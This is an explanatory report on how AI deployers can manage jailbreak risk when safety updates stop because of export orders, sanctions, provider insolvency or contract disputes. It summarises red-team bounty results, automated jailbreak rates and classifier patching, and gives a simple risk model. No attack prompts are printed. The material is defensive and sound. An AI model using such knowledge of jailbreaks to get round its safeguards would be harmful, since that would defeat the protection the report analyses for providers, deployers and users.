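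A provider can respond quickly to new attacks because a few examples are often enough to block similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six kinds of jailbreak on three language models, each behind a classifier that screened requests. They took one successful example of each kind, used another model to generate as many as a thousand variations on it, and retrained the classifier on the results. The attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240. The success rate of altered versions that the classifier had not seen fell by a factor of more than 15.

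Peng and colleagues also say that this approach works only if somebody notices a new jailbreak and responds before attackers do much harm with it, and if no single successful attack would be catastrophic.

The approach has since become normal practice, and Anthropic's repair of the Fable 5 classifier followed the same pattern. Sangfor has automated most of the work. Ming and colleagues report that updating a classifier for a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human effort, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The automated system handled 14 of the 15 threats, and Sangfor's staff took over the other after the system failed twice.

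Anthropic has also tried to make classifiers that are harder to break. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written constitution. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for breaking it. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions about weapons of mass destruction in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests. A more practical version refused over 95% of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without classifiers, and refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic.

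A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that testers had broken a system of the same general design, and compared that system with three successors. The paper counted a jailbreak as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and as universal if it got them to all eight.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks among them |
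|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version tried on live traffic in December 2025 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers estimated that the universal jailbreaks against the earlier design took them an average of 27 hours each. A deployer whose updates stopped at that design would have kept all four weaknesses. The two studies don't show how one classifier weakens over time, because they tested different versions with different questions. They still show that a clean result after thousands of hours of testing doesn't guarantee another in the next few thousand.

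The zeros in the table need similar caution, because experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. Testers found only one serious jailbreak in the newest system in 198,000 attempts, but this is limited evidence of progress. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found about four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

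AISI measures safeguards by how long experts take to break them. In one comparison, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past a model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. A second model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. Some providers' defences evidently improved fast, but because AISI tested two different models, the comparison doesn't show how long the second model would stay that hard to break after its updates stopped. The 10-minute result does show how little work is left for an attacker once somebody else has published a jailbreak that still works.

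Some deployers won't have much protection to lose. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, AISI, 2025) reports that safeguards against biological misuse take five hours to break, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The bank is mostly worried about fraud, so its assistant's safeguards may take closer to 10 minutes to break even before updates stop.

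An attacker who gets past the safeguards can expect a fully capable model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, and the most capable of the five lost very little of its ability on biology tests. Current production classifiers stop most of those jailbreaks, but that is reassuring only while the classifiers are kept up to date. Some of the harm does shrink with age, because as free models catch up, someone who wants general know-how has less reason to break into an old assistant. But an attacker who wants access to the bank's customer accounts still has a reason to break in, because a free model can't provide that access.

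### A simple estimate

A deployer can put a rough number on the risk. Suppose that new jailbreak techniques appear at random times, at an average rate of r a month, and that each works on the frozen copy with probability p, whether or not the others did. Working techniques then appear at a rate of rp a month, and the expected number after t months is rpt. For independent events at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none is exp(−rpt), so the chance of at least one is:

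1 − exp(−rpt)

If r = 2 and p = 0.1, a working technique appears every five months on average. These values are illustrative, not measured. The chance that at least one working technique has appeared reaches 50% after about three and a half months and about 70% after six months, when the expected number is 1.2.

Now suppose the provider is still there and patches each working technique after two weeks. The average number of unpatched techniques is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long each stays open, which is 0.2 per month × 0.46 months, or about 0.09. Without patches, 1.2 techniques accumulate by the end of six months. The average over that period is half that, 0.6, which is a fairer comparison with 0.09.

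The patched system also gets an average of 1.2 new bypasses in six months, but each lasts two weeks. Patching helps a great deal if an attacker needs many sessions to do serious harm, but much less if one answer or one payment is enough. That is why Peng and colleagues limited their case to low-stakes failures.

The result depends heavily on rp, which can be checked against Sangfor's experience of fifteen threats in two months, or 7.5 a month. Only some of those threats were jailbreak techniques, so the last row of this table is based on the assumption that half were, the same share as among the six that Ming and colleagues studied.

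| Working techniques a month (rp) | Chance of at least one after a month | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| 0.2 (the illustrative inputs) | 18% | 70% | 91% |
| 3.75 (half of Sangfor's count) | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At the highest rate, the chance passes 50% within the first week. Sangfor's classifier is small, and its staff collect attacks from many customers and published research, so a single deployer would probably run into fewer. Even so, 0.2 looks more likely too low than too high for a public service.

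### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes a steady rate. If better tools for attackers made r double every six months, the chance after six months would be 82% instead of 70%.

The estimate also assumes that one technique's failure doesn't affect the next one's chances. This is doubtful, because a classifier that stops one jailbreak often stops similar ones. Suppose the bank thinks its copy is equally likely to be strong, with p = 0.01, or weak, with p = 0.19. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of a bypass within six months drops to 51%. If a bypass appears in that time, the chance that the copy is weak rises to 89%, and the bank should expect more bypasses.

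The same jailbreak technique can also fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* generated ten answers to each prompt and scored how far the jailbreak had succeeded. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum. A deployer that tries each new technique only once will therefore underestimate p, because a real attacker can try again.

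The formula's biggest omission may be the weaknesses already present at the cutoff. It counts only techniques that appear later, but AISI's record suggests that a typical system already has undiscovered universal jailbreaks. The formula also leaves out attackers who work on the frozen copy directly. Since no updates fix the weaknesses they find, everything they learn stays useful, and even slow work can succeed.

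### Isolated systems with few users

The formula gives the chance that a working technique exists, not the chance that anyone uses it against the deployer. These chances may be close for a public website, but they differ widely for an internal system with a few hundred vetted users and no outside connection. The 70% figure alone does not justify treating that system's cutoff as an emergency.

As an illustration, assume a 1% monthly chance, a, that somebody on the isolated system tries a given working technique. The chance that somebody has used a working technique by month t is then 1 − exp(−rp[t − (1 − exp(−at))/a]). With r and p as before, that is about 3.5% after six months and 41% after two years. The risk grows slowly at first, then faster as more working techniques appear and the older ones have longer to spread. Isolation gives the operator a good deal of time to find a replacement,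 but it doesn't make a frozen copy safe to keep indefinitely.

The 1% estimate could also be badly wrong. Vetting the users doesn't stop outsiders from planting instructions in documents. An isolated operator sees very few attacks, so it has little to learn from and may not notice if its estimate was too low.

### Updates that make behaviour worse

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that updates can also do harm, because even well-meant changes to a model's weights can make it lose earlier training, including safety training. They developed a way to calculate how far the weights can move while the model provably still meets a chosen standard. They tested it on image recognition, hate-speech classification and adapting models to other languages, which is still far from certifying updates to a leading commercial model.

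Sangfor's results include a small regression in safety. An update that taught the classifier to catch one kind of misinformation lowered its score on reproduced examples of one jailbreak technique from 78 to 71, although its score on live examples of the same technique rose from 57 to 63. Sangfor's automated system holds back any update that lowers the score on an earlier threat by more than five points, but it didn't catch this drop because the classifier had not yet been updated for that technique.

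Deployers run into regressions too. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 programming and formatting prompts to seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Some newer models returned errors or empty output on tasks that needed structured data, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change, but the failure could have been chance, because they found that identical prompts could pass on one run and fail on another.

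Chishti and colleagues also cite larger incidents. Anthropic's account of three bugs in August 2025 included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Earlier research on GPT-4 found that the share of code it generated that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. These incidents are good reasons to test updates, but they don't show that updates make models easier to jailbreak, and Chishti and colleagues didn't test resistance to attack.

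Testing is harder if the deployer doesn't know that anything has changed. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or numbered model names, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 for several successive versions of the underlying model. Six of the nine also restrict benchmarking or competitive use in their terms of service, which may discourage outsiders from checking. Abraham and Bucknall measured only what providers disclose, so it remains unclear how often silent updates make a model less safe.

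Chishti and colleagues recommend that deployers write down what the model must do, group their tests by type of risk, and block any update that fails. Deployers who follow this advice should add a set of jailbreaks to the tests. They can only block updates they control, such as a move to a new model version.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much risk the delay adds. If testing adds two weeks to the two weeks a patch already takes, the average number of open bypasses rises from 0.09 to about 0.18, still well below the average of 0.6 over six months without patches. A deployer mainly worried about bad updates is therefore usually better off delaying updates to test them than refusing them.

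## Preparing for a government order that cuts off supply

A deployer can choose how long to test an update only if the provider is still allowed to send it. A government order can suddenly make sending it illegal, even if the update would fix a known jailbreak. What the deployer loses depends on the kind of order and on whether the model runs on the deployer's machines or someone else's.

### What each kind of order forbids

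The US government has used three kinds of order against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In 2017 it told federal agencies to remove the company's products. In June 2024 it barred Kaspersky from supplying its software to any US customer. On the same day it added three Kaspersky companies to the Entity List, a register of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, mentions all three orders in *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024).

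The 2017 order was a procurement ban, which limits what the government itself buys and uses. The supplier can keep serving everyone else, as Anthropic did after the Pentagon excluded it. Export controls limit which technology may go to which countries and people. *Thought for the week*, lawyer Hengesbaugh's column on the Fable 5 order, explains that US export controls can also cover foreigners already in the country, because the law treats giving them access to controlled technology as a "deemed export".

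Sanctions commonly forbid others to pay or supply a targeted country, company or person, and may also restrict technical help. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014), the core of the EU's trade restrictions on Russia, defines "technical assistance" broadly enough to include repairs, testing and maintenance. Helping a customer retrain a classifier would probably fall under that definition.

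| Order | Access | Payment | Technical help | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Ends for government users, sometimes for contractors | Government stops buying | Still lawful for other customers | Still lawful for other customers |
| Export control | Ends for the people or places named, unless licensed | Usually unaffected | Barred if it passes on controlled technology | Need a licence or an exception |
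| Sanctions on the deployer | Usually ends | Usually barred | Usually barred | Usually barred, with some exceptions |
| Ban on the supplier | Installed copies may keep running | New contracts barred | General advice may continue | Barred after any wind-down period |

These are typical effects, and the wording of a particular order can change any of them.

### Why a safety fix may need permission

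A patch is software, so sending one abroad counts as an export. US export rules make an exception for bug fixes. Under the eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, a supplier may send a customer that lawfully received the original software an update that only corrects errors, as long as the update does not "enhance the functional capacities" of the original software.

It isn't clear how this exception applies to AI. A classifier retrained to block one new jailbreak looks like a bug fix. A new model version that resists the jailbreak and also writes better code probably doesn't, and providers often deliver both improvements in one release. An update that reduces false alarms is harder to categorize, because afterwards the system answers requests it used to refuse. The exception also assumes that the customer received some software. That fits a copy of the model on the bank's own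 machines much better than a hosted model, from which the bank received only answers.

The UK has a different exception. *Part 7 Exceptions and licences* (2022), from its Russia sanctions regulations, exempts "software updates for civilian use" from some trade prohibitions, unless they are for the military. A bank's classifier update might qualify for the UK exception but still be illegal under another country's rules.

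Even the US exception may be unavailable if the customer is on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 affiliates to the list on May 16, 2019. Four days later it had to issue a *Temporary General License* (2019) so that suppliers could keep sending patches.

A licence is permission to do something that an order otherwise forbids. A general licence covers anyone who meets its conditions, while a specific licence requires an application. The Huawei licence was general and initially lasted 90 days. It allowed updates for networks under contracts signed by May 16 and for phones on sale by then. It also allowed people to tell Huawei about security vulnerabilities in its products, which might otherwise have needed permission.

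BIS extended the licence in August 2019 but clarified that it covered patches only if they added no new functions, according to Cooley's *Commerce Department Extends Huawei Reprieve, Adds 46 Affiliates* (2019). Applications for anything else still faced a "presumption of denial". AJOT's *DOC issues expected final 90-day extension of temporary general license authorizations* reports that, with a later extension, the Commerce Department told companies to work out what they would lose when the licence ended and prepare their own applications. The licence expired on August 13, 2020. The Commerce Department (2020) replaced it with a permanent but much narrower permission covering only security research needed to keep existing networks and equipment reliable.

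The licence therefore kept patches legal for about 15 months, through repeated extensions. That is long enough to replace most systems, but a company that kept expecting another extension could have had no replacement ready when the licence finally expired.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 9 to July 1, 2026

Anthropic's customers had no such period when the US government restricted its two newest models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, describes the restriction as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

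Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 had the company's strongest safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and took effect immediately. The order required the company to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own employees. It gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

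On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a limited set of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because it had only a few users and they were known. This partial return would not have helped the bank, because its website assistant is open to the public and the bank can't check a visitor's nationality any better than Anthropic could.

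The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1 through Anthropic's own services. Anthropic gave no date for customers who bought it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft, and promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible. A deployer that uses a cloud partner should allow for this extra delay.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government acted on the Amazon researchers' report. According to Bove, officials feared that hostile actors could use such a jailbreak to get past the safeguards. Anthropic thought the technique was narrow and didn't justify withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases, because no provider can prevent all jailbreaks.

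Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. On June 12 it described a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On June 30 it added that the model had also written code to exploit one of them. Its finding that weaker models could do the same things is still good evidence that the demonstration revealed little new danger, but it is weaker evidence about what the technique might have found in harder code. According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

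The retrained classifier raised more false alarms, and its block rate of more than 99% applies only to the reported technique, so variations may get through more often. Anthropic says the model may still provide some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so the patch may have done more to settle the dispute than to stop attackers.

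Part of the trouble was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is developing a draft scale for this, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale adds up four scores, and reviewers may raise the total if it seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack would get the top rating, CJS-4. An example copied from common tutorials would get CJS-0, as would the Amazon technique if Anthropic is right that it offered nothing beyond existing tools.

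The rating can change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in 2021. A model that found it before then would have given an attacker an enormous advantage, but any scanner can find it now. Of the four scores, a frozen copy's capability score would tend to fall as free tools catch up, while its score for how easily others can obtain the technique would tend to rise as people share it.

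The scale would help a deployer guess whether a reported jailbreak will alarm officials, but no government has to follow it, and in June officials acted on a report that the provider considered minor.

### What customers used instead

Both models were hosted, so customers lost the models and their safeguards together, and nobody was left running an unpatched copy of Fable 5. When Fable 5 returned, it already had the new classifier. The case therefore provides no evidence of how quickly a frozen copy becomes unsafe. During those 19 days, the safety of customers' systems depended on what they used instead, such as Opus 4.8, a competitor's model or an open-weight one.

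Fable 5 was also only three days old, so many customers probably still had a working setup for their previous model and could go back to it. Switching back would have been much harder after a year of building on Fable 5.

Greenberg Traurig's lawyers warned that owners of software that automatically adopts the newest model might not know they depended on Fable 5. They advised companies to check model names, aliases and fallback rules, to record when access ended and which model replaced it, and to check the replacement against internal policies and customer commitments before sending it any work. A deployer that waits until after an order to test a substitute will have to choose between an untested model and no service.

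If the bank had held Fable 5 on its own isolated machines, it might have faced a worse safety problem. It would have had a frozen copy with a publicly reported jailbreak, and Anthropic might have needed a licence to send the new classifier to a foreign bank.

### Kaspersky: installed software without updates

The Kaspersky ban left people with antivirus software that no longer received updates. Antivirus software recognises malicious programs partly through signatures, descriptions of known threats that the maker constantly updates. Without updates, the software keeps working but gets worse at recognising new attacks, as a safety classifier does.

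The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its ban on Kaspersky on June 20, 2024. The *Final Determination* (2024) barred Kaspersky from signing new US customers from July 20. From September 29, the company could no longer send signature or software updates, or run the Kaspersky Security Network, which analyses suspicious files from users' computers. BIS said it allowed the 101 days between the announcement and the end of updates so that people could find alternatives.

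Customers could legally keep using Kaspersky's software, but at their own risk. According to THE Journal's *Feds Ban Kaspersky Sales, Citing 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (2024), the ban covered US citizens and businesses wherever they were, including foreign branches. A US bank therefore couldn't have kept receiving updates by running the software from its London office.

One of BIS's reasons for the ban was that Russia could make Kaspersky withhold signature updates from chosen customers, leaving them open to attack. The ban itself ended updates for all US customers, but it set a public deadline they could prepare for, whereas they might never have noticed secret, selective withholding. The ban still shows that a government may knowingly accept weaker protection for people who don't switch products in time.

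The ban exempted purely informational threat intelligence, training and advice. After September 29, Kaspersky's staff could still tell a US customer about a new kind of attack, but they couldn't send the signature that would block it.

Many home users didn't choose their replacement. Kaspersky arranged to transfer about a million US customers to UltraAV, a product of the US company Pango Group, according to Neowin's *Kaspersky users suddenly finding "UltraAV" automatically installed on their PC, here's why*. UltraAV says emails about the transition went out from September 5, but The Hacker News (2024) reports they apparently didn't say the switch would be automatic. Some people turned on their computers, found security software they had never installed and suspected an infection. They were probably safer than they would have been with antivirus software that no longer received updates. A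 business should still want to vet a replacement before giving it deep access to company machines.

Umbelino and Olcott's *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban* measures how many organisations stopped using Kaspersky. They work for the security-ratings company Bitsight, which can see internet addresses contacting Kaspersky's update servers. By November 30, two months after updates had to stop, 58% of the US organisations they had seen using Kaspersky in April appeared to have stopped. More than 1,000 had not, including 19 government agencies. In Germany, where the government had only issued a warning, the number fell by 69%.

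Some of these connections may have come from researchers studying the servers, and a computer can contact an update server without receiving an update. Umbelino and Olcott also didn't measure infections, so their data doesn't show how much harm the remaining users suffered. The figures do suggest that many organisations will keep using security software after its updates stop, even with three months' notice and a public warning. The bank's managers could easily do the same with an assistant that still answers customers politely.

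### Nayara Energy: two suppliers, two kinds of loss

Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries, lost a service from one supplier and updates from another. The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, partly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it.

Microsoft then suspended its services. *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2025) reports that employees couldn't reach their official email or company data and turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for communication. Nayara objected that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of EU law and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services on July 30, two days after the court issued notice of the case and before the scheduled hearing (WorldECR, 2025). Microsoft said it was still discussing the matter with the EU. A supplier may thus cut off a customer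 before establishing whether the law requires it.

The German company SAP, whose software handles Nayara's accounting, supply chain and much else, suspended support on September 2. Nayara lost access to the update portal and to SAP's technical experts. It alleged in its court petition, described in Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*, that missing patches and bug fixes created "systemic vulnerabilities" and that after 18 years of customisation it could not switch to any alternative.

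Nayara's lawyers also told the court that an Indian tax change on September 22 had left the company unable to issue invoices because its software needed an update. SAP's lawyer replied that SAP had released no such patch to anyone. Whichever side was right, a change in the rules that software must follow can make it unusable if it no longer receives updates, even without an attack.

Nayara argued that EU law didn't apply because its contract was with SAP's Indian subsidiary. The subsidiary answered that it couldn't provide support without its German parent, and that its officials could go to jail in Germany if it restored the service. According to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*, the judge refused to order immediate restoration, saying that things were not in SAP India's control. The case was still pending in March 2026.

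### What a deployer can arrange in advance

If the bank is in Europe and its provider is American, it could switch to a European provider, which would have spared it the June 2026 suspension. But a local provider may depend on a foreign parent, as SAP India did, or on foreign engineers or a foreign cloud. The bank needs to know who writes the updates and which governments can stop those people from sending them. A domestic provider also doesn't protect the bank from its own government. Anthropic's US customers, for example, lost Fable 5 along with everyone else.

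Using two providers from different countries is safer but more expensive. One US order might still stop both if they run on the same American cloud. Hengesbaugh recommends building in more than one model where feasible. He also suggests companies find out which of their staff could keep using a model if a government restricted it by nationality. That would help with an internal tool for the bank's analysts, though not with its public assistant.

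A local copy protects the bank against a sudden loss of service, but the copy will receive no updates and may be unlawful to use. Kaspersky's customers were free to keep their software, but another order might forbid use as well as supply, and some contracts require the deployer to delete its copy when the subscription ends. If the model itself is under export control, the bank may also have to keep some of its staff from accessing it. Placing the materials with an escrow agent doesn't remove the legal risk, since the agent might need a licence to release them.

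The provider usually has to obtain any licence, because it is the exporter. The bank can ask which exception or licence the provider would rely on to send a classifier update, and have an application drafted in advance. It can also ask the provider to package safety fixes separately from new capabilities, so that the fixes would fit more easily within a bug-fix exception. These steps don't guarantee permission, because the government can refuse an application or let a licence expire, and a US licence doesn't lift EU sanctions. An order like the one in June 2026 also leaves no time to apply before it takes effect.

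The bank should also ask for early warning of government investigations. BIS sent Kaspersky a subpoena in May 2022, more than two years before updates ended, but customers had only 101 days' notice. A contract could require the provider to disclose such an investigation where the law allows it. Such a clause wouldn't have helped with Fable 5, because Anthropic had to comply with the order on the day it received it.

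Finally, the bank could arrange to receive written warnings about new attacks separately from software updates. The Kaspersky ban allowed such services to continue, although other orders may not. A warning is only useful if someone at the bank can use it to write a new rule or retrain a classifier, so the bank would need that person, and a classifier it is free to change, before the order arrives.

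## Preparing for insolvency or a contract dispute

A government order can stop a provider from sending a patch it has already written. An insolvent provider is usually free to send patches but can't pay people to write them. In a contract dispute, the provider can write and send patches but chooses not to. A good contract helps the deployer a great deal in a dispute, because a solvent provider can lose money by breaking it. It helps much less in an insolvency, when the deployer usually has to claim compensation alongside the provider's other creditors.

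### From the first layoffs to the sale

A provider that is short of cash has to keep its model running, because customers stop paying when the model fails. It can more easily lay off the people who look for new jailbreaks, since customers may not notice for months. Distressed companies have often cut security spending and staff, according to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a guide by the US law firm Baker Donelson.

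The bank's assistant may lose much of its protection at this stage. In the earlier illustrative estimate, the average number of unpatched jailbreaks was 0.09 when each patch took two weeks and 0.6 over six months without patches. If the remaining staff took two months over each patch, the average would be 0.4. On these numbers, more than half of the increase expected from a cutoff could occur while the provider is still in business.

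Many providers also rent the computers their models run on. If a provider stops paying, the hosting company can suspend its account, and the model and its safeguards go offline at the same time.

In the United States, a company that files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code normally keeps trading while it reorganises. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over and sells what the company owns to pay its creditors. The trustee needs the court's permission to run the business even for a short time, so a hosted model may go offline very soon after a Chapter 7 filing. The filing stops most creditors, including the hosting company, from collecting old debts, but somebody has to pay for any computing used after the filing.

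The trustee also decides which unfinished contracts to keep and which to "reject", or stop performing. In Chapter 7, a contract generally counts as rejected if the trustee does nothing about it for 60 days, so the bank could lose its right to support without receiving a letter saying so.

Some providers build their product on another company's model and need that company's licence to keep operating. US courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep such a licence without the owner's consent. Baker Donelson explains that in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a company can't keep a licence that it would be unable to transfer, even if it doesn't plan to transfer it. The First Circuit allows the company to keep the licence for its own use. A provider that might have survived by reorganising could therefore lose its model because of where it filed for bankruptcy.

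Finally, the trustee sells the assets. A buyer may want the weights but not the bank's support contract, or may want the engineers for other work. It may also want the data, but a trustee generally can't sell personal information in violation of the company's privacy policy unless a privacy ombudsman reviews the sale and the court approves it. Baker Donelson describes this process in the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, where the court also held that state privacy laws still applied to the sale.

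That protection may not cover the bank's customers. The Bankruptcy Code defines personal information as details that people gave the bankrupt company to get something for personal or household use, but the bank's customers gave their details to the bank, which passed them to the provider. The bank should therefore rely on its own contract to limit what the provider may store and sell, and keep storage periods short. The provider's files may also include descriptions of jailbreaks that worked on the bank's assistant, and a buyer might guard these less carefully than the provider did.

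### Builder.ai and the Moxie robot

Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, announced in May 2025 that it was entering insolvency proceedings, after a lender took $37 million from its accounts. According to press reports, it owed about $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft for cloud services. Its parent company's Chapter 7 case began in Delaware in June.

Baker Donelson notes that the case was largely about allegations of fraud and exaggerated AI abilities, so it did little to settle how courts will treat model weights or AI licences. It is also weak evidence about safeguards, because Builder.ai made apps to order and didn't sell a model that needed jailbreak fixes. But the cloud debts show that a hosting company may let a large customer owe it a great deal, so uninterrupted service is poor evidence that a provider can pay its bills.

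Moxie was a talking robot for children that cost about $800. In December 2024, its maker, Embodied, told owners that a funding round had fallen through and the company was closing. Moxie relied on Embodied's cloud service to hold conversations, so it would lose that ability when the service shut down. Embodied said it couldn't generally offer refunds, and gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children.

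Later that month, Embodied announced that owners could keep their robots working by running free software called OpenMoxie on a home computer in place of the company's servers. They first had to install an update from Embodied while its servers were still up. An owner who was away that month, or whose robot was in a cupboard, could miss the update.

OpenMoxie restored the robot's speech without Embodied's staff overseeing it. The software sent conversations to a commercial language model through the owner's account, so parents now chose the model's instructions and had to monitor what it told their children. The conversations no longer went through Embodied, but they still went to a model provider. A bank that revived its assistant this way would have a working service but no safety team to oversee it.

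### The right to keep a licence

Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code in 1988, after a court let a bankrupt company take back a technology licence from a customer. The section applies when a company that licensed intellectual property to a customer goes bankrupt and the trustee rejects the contract. The customer can then either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep using the licensed property until the contract expires.

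A customer that keeps its licence must keep paying royalties, and can't deduct anything for what the provider has stopped doing. It can enforce any exclusive rights in the contract against the trustee, but it can't force the trustee to carry out the provider's other duties, such as retraining a classifier or answering a call about an attack. The customer's rights are those that existed immediately before the bankruptcy began, so the bank would have a legal right to a copy of the model as it stood then, without later updates.

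A bank that runs a provider's model on its own machines can prepare for updates stopping by having the contract price them separately from the licence. Suppose the bank pays $1 million a year for both. If the contract calls the whole sum a licence fee, the bank may have to keep paying $1 million for a model that nobody maintains. If the contract charges $600,000 for the licence and $400,000 for updates, the bank has a much better case for stopping the $400,000 payment and spending the money on its own safety staff.

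Before the trustee has decided, the bank can also make a written request that requires the trustee either to perform the contract or to hand over the licensed property, as far as the contract provides for this. The bank should send the request straight away, because the people who know where the classifier's files are may be leaving that week.

Section 365(n) protects the customer only for the length of the contract, plus any extension the customer has a right to demand. A one-year subscription therefore gives at most one year of protection unless the bank has a right to renew. Google's terms for disconnected systems require the customer to delete its copies when the subscription ends, so a customer needs a right to renew to be sure of keeping them.

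The Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets but doesn't mention AI models. The law firm Baker Donelson thinks a licence to weights that the provider has kept as a trade secret probably qualifies as an intellectual property licence. Weights count as a trade secret only if they are reasonably protected, and a failing provider may have laid off the people who protected them. Those layoffs could weaken the bank's claim to keep the model, as well as slowing patches.

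### Does access to a hosted model count?

Most deployers use a hosted model and have no copy of it. The bank's contract may provide for a service without licensing any weights. Baker Donelson warns that a contract framed around "access services" may fall outside section 365(n). No court seems to have decided this question for a large AI model.

A deployer could argue that it has a licence to use the provider's software, since every request makes the software run. Winning that argument wouldn't help much, because Section 365(n) would let the deployer keep a right to use the model but wouldn't make the trustee pay for the electricity, chips and engineers needed to keep it running.

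The Supreme Court's decision in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019) has the same limit. The court held that rejecting a contract is a breach and doesn't cancel rights the customer already has, which helps customers whose licences fall outside section 365(n). But a promise to keep a server running is a promise of future work, and when a bankrupt company breaks such a promise, the customer normally gets only a claim for damages.

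The bank may be better off getting the model through a cloud partner. If Amazon runs the model on its own machines under a licence from the provider, Amazon can use section 365(n) to keep it. The bank has no such right, so it depends on Amazon's decision. The bank could ask Amazon in advance whether it would keep serving the model, and who would then retrain the classifiers.

Customers with a copy on their own machines are in the strongest legal position in the United States, but not everywhere. Section 103 of Germany's Insolvency Code lets the administrator choose whether to perform a contract that neither side has fully performed. If the administrator refuses, the customer generally has a claim for damages. Germany has no equivalent of section 365(n). The government proposed one in 2007, but parliament never enacted it.

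In 2015 Germany's Federal Court of Justice indicated that an insolvency administrator may be unable to reject a licence if both sides have already done their main part, for example when the customer has paid a single price for it. A contract with monthly fees and continuing safety updates doesn't fit that description. A German deployer might therefore do better with a paid-up licence for its copy of the model and a separate agreement for updates. It would still lose the updates but have a better chance of lawfully keeping the model.

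### Windsurf and Cursor

Two disputes over AI coding tools show how much the notice given by providers can vary. In both, the provider objected to the company that owned the customer or might soon own it.

Windsurf's coding assistant relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In June 2025, amid press reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to them. Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, said that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity. According to *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter essay credited to ChatGPT, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan publicly gave the possible sale as a major reason. Kaplan also said Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to give it to long-term customers.

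Windsurf found some replacement capacity through other hosting companies and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. Its customers had lost part of their service because of a planned sale to OpenAI, which then fell through. Cognition, another AI coding company, bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored its access.

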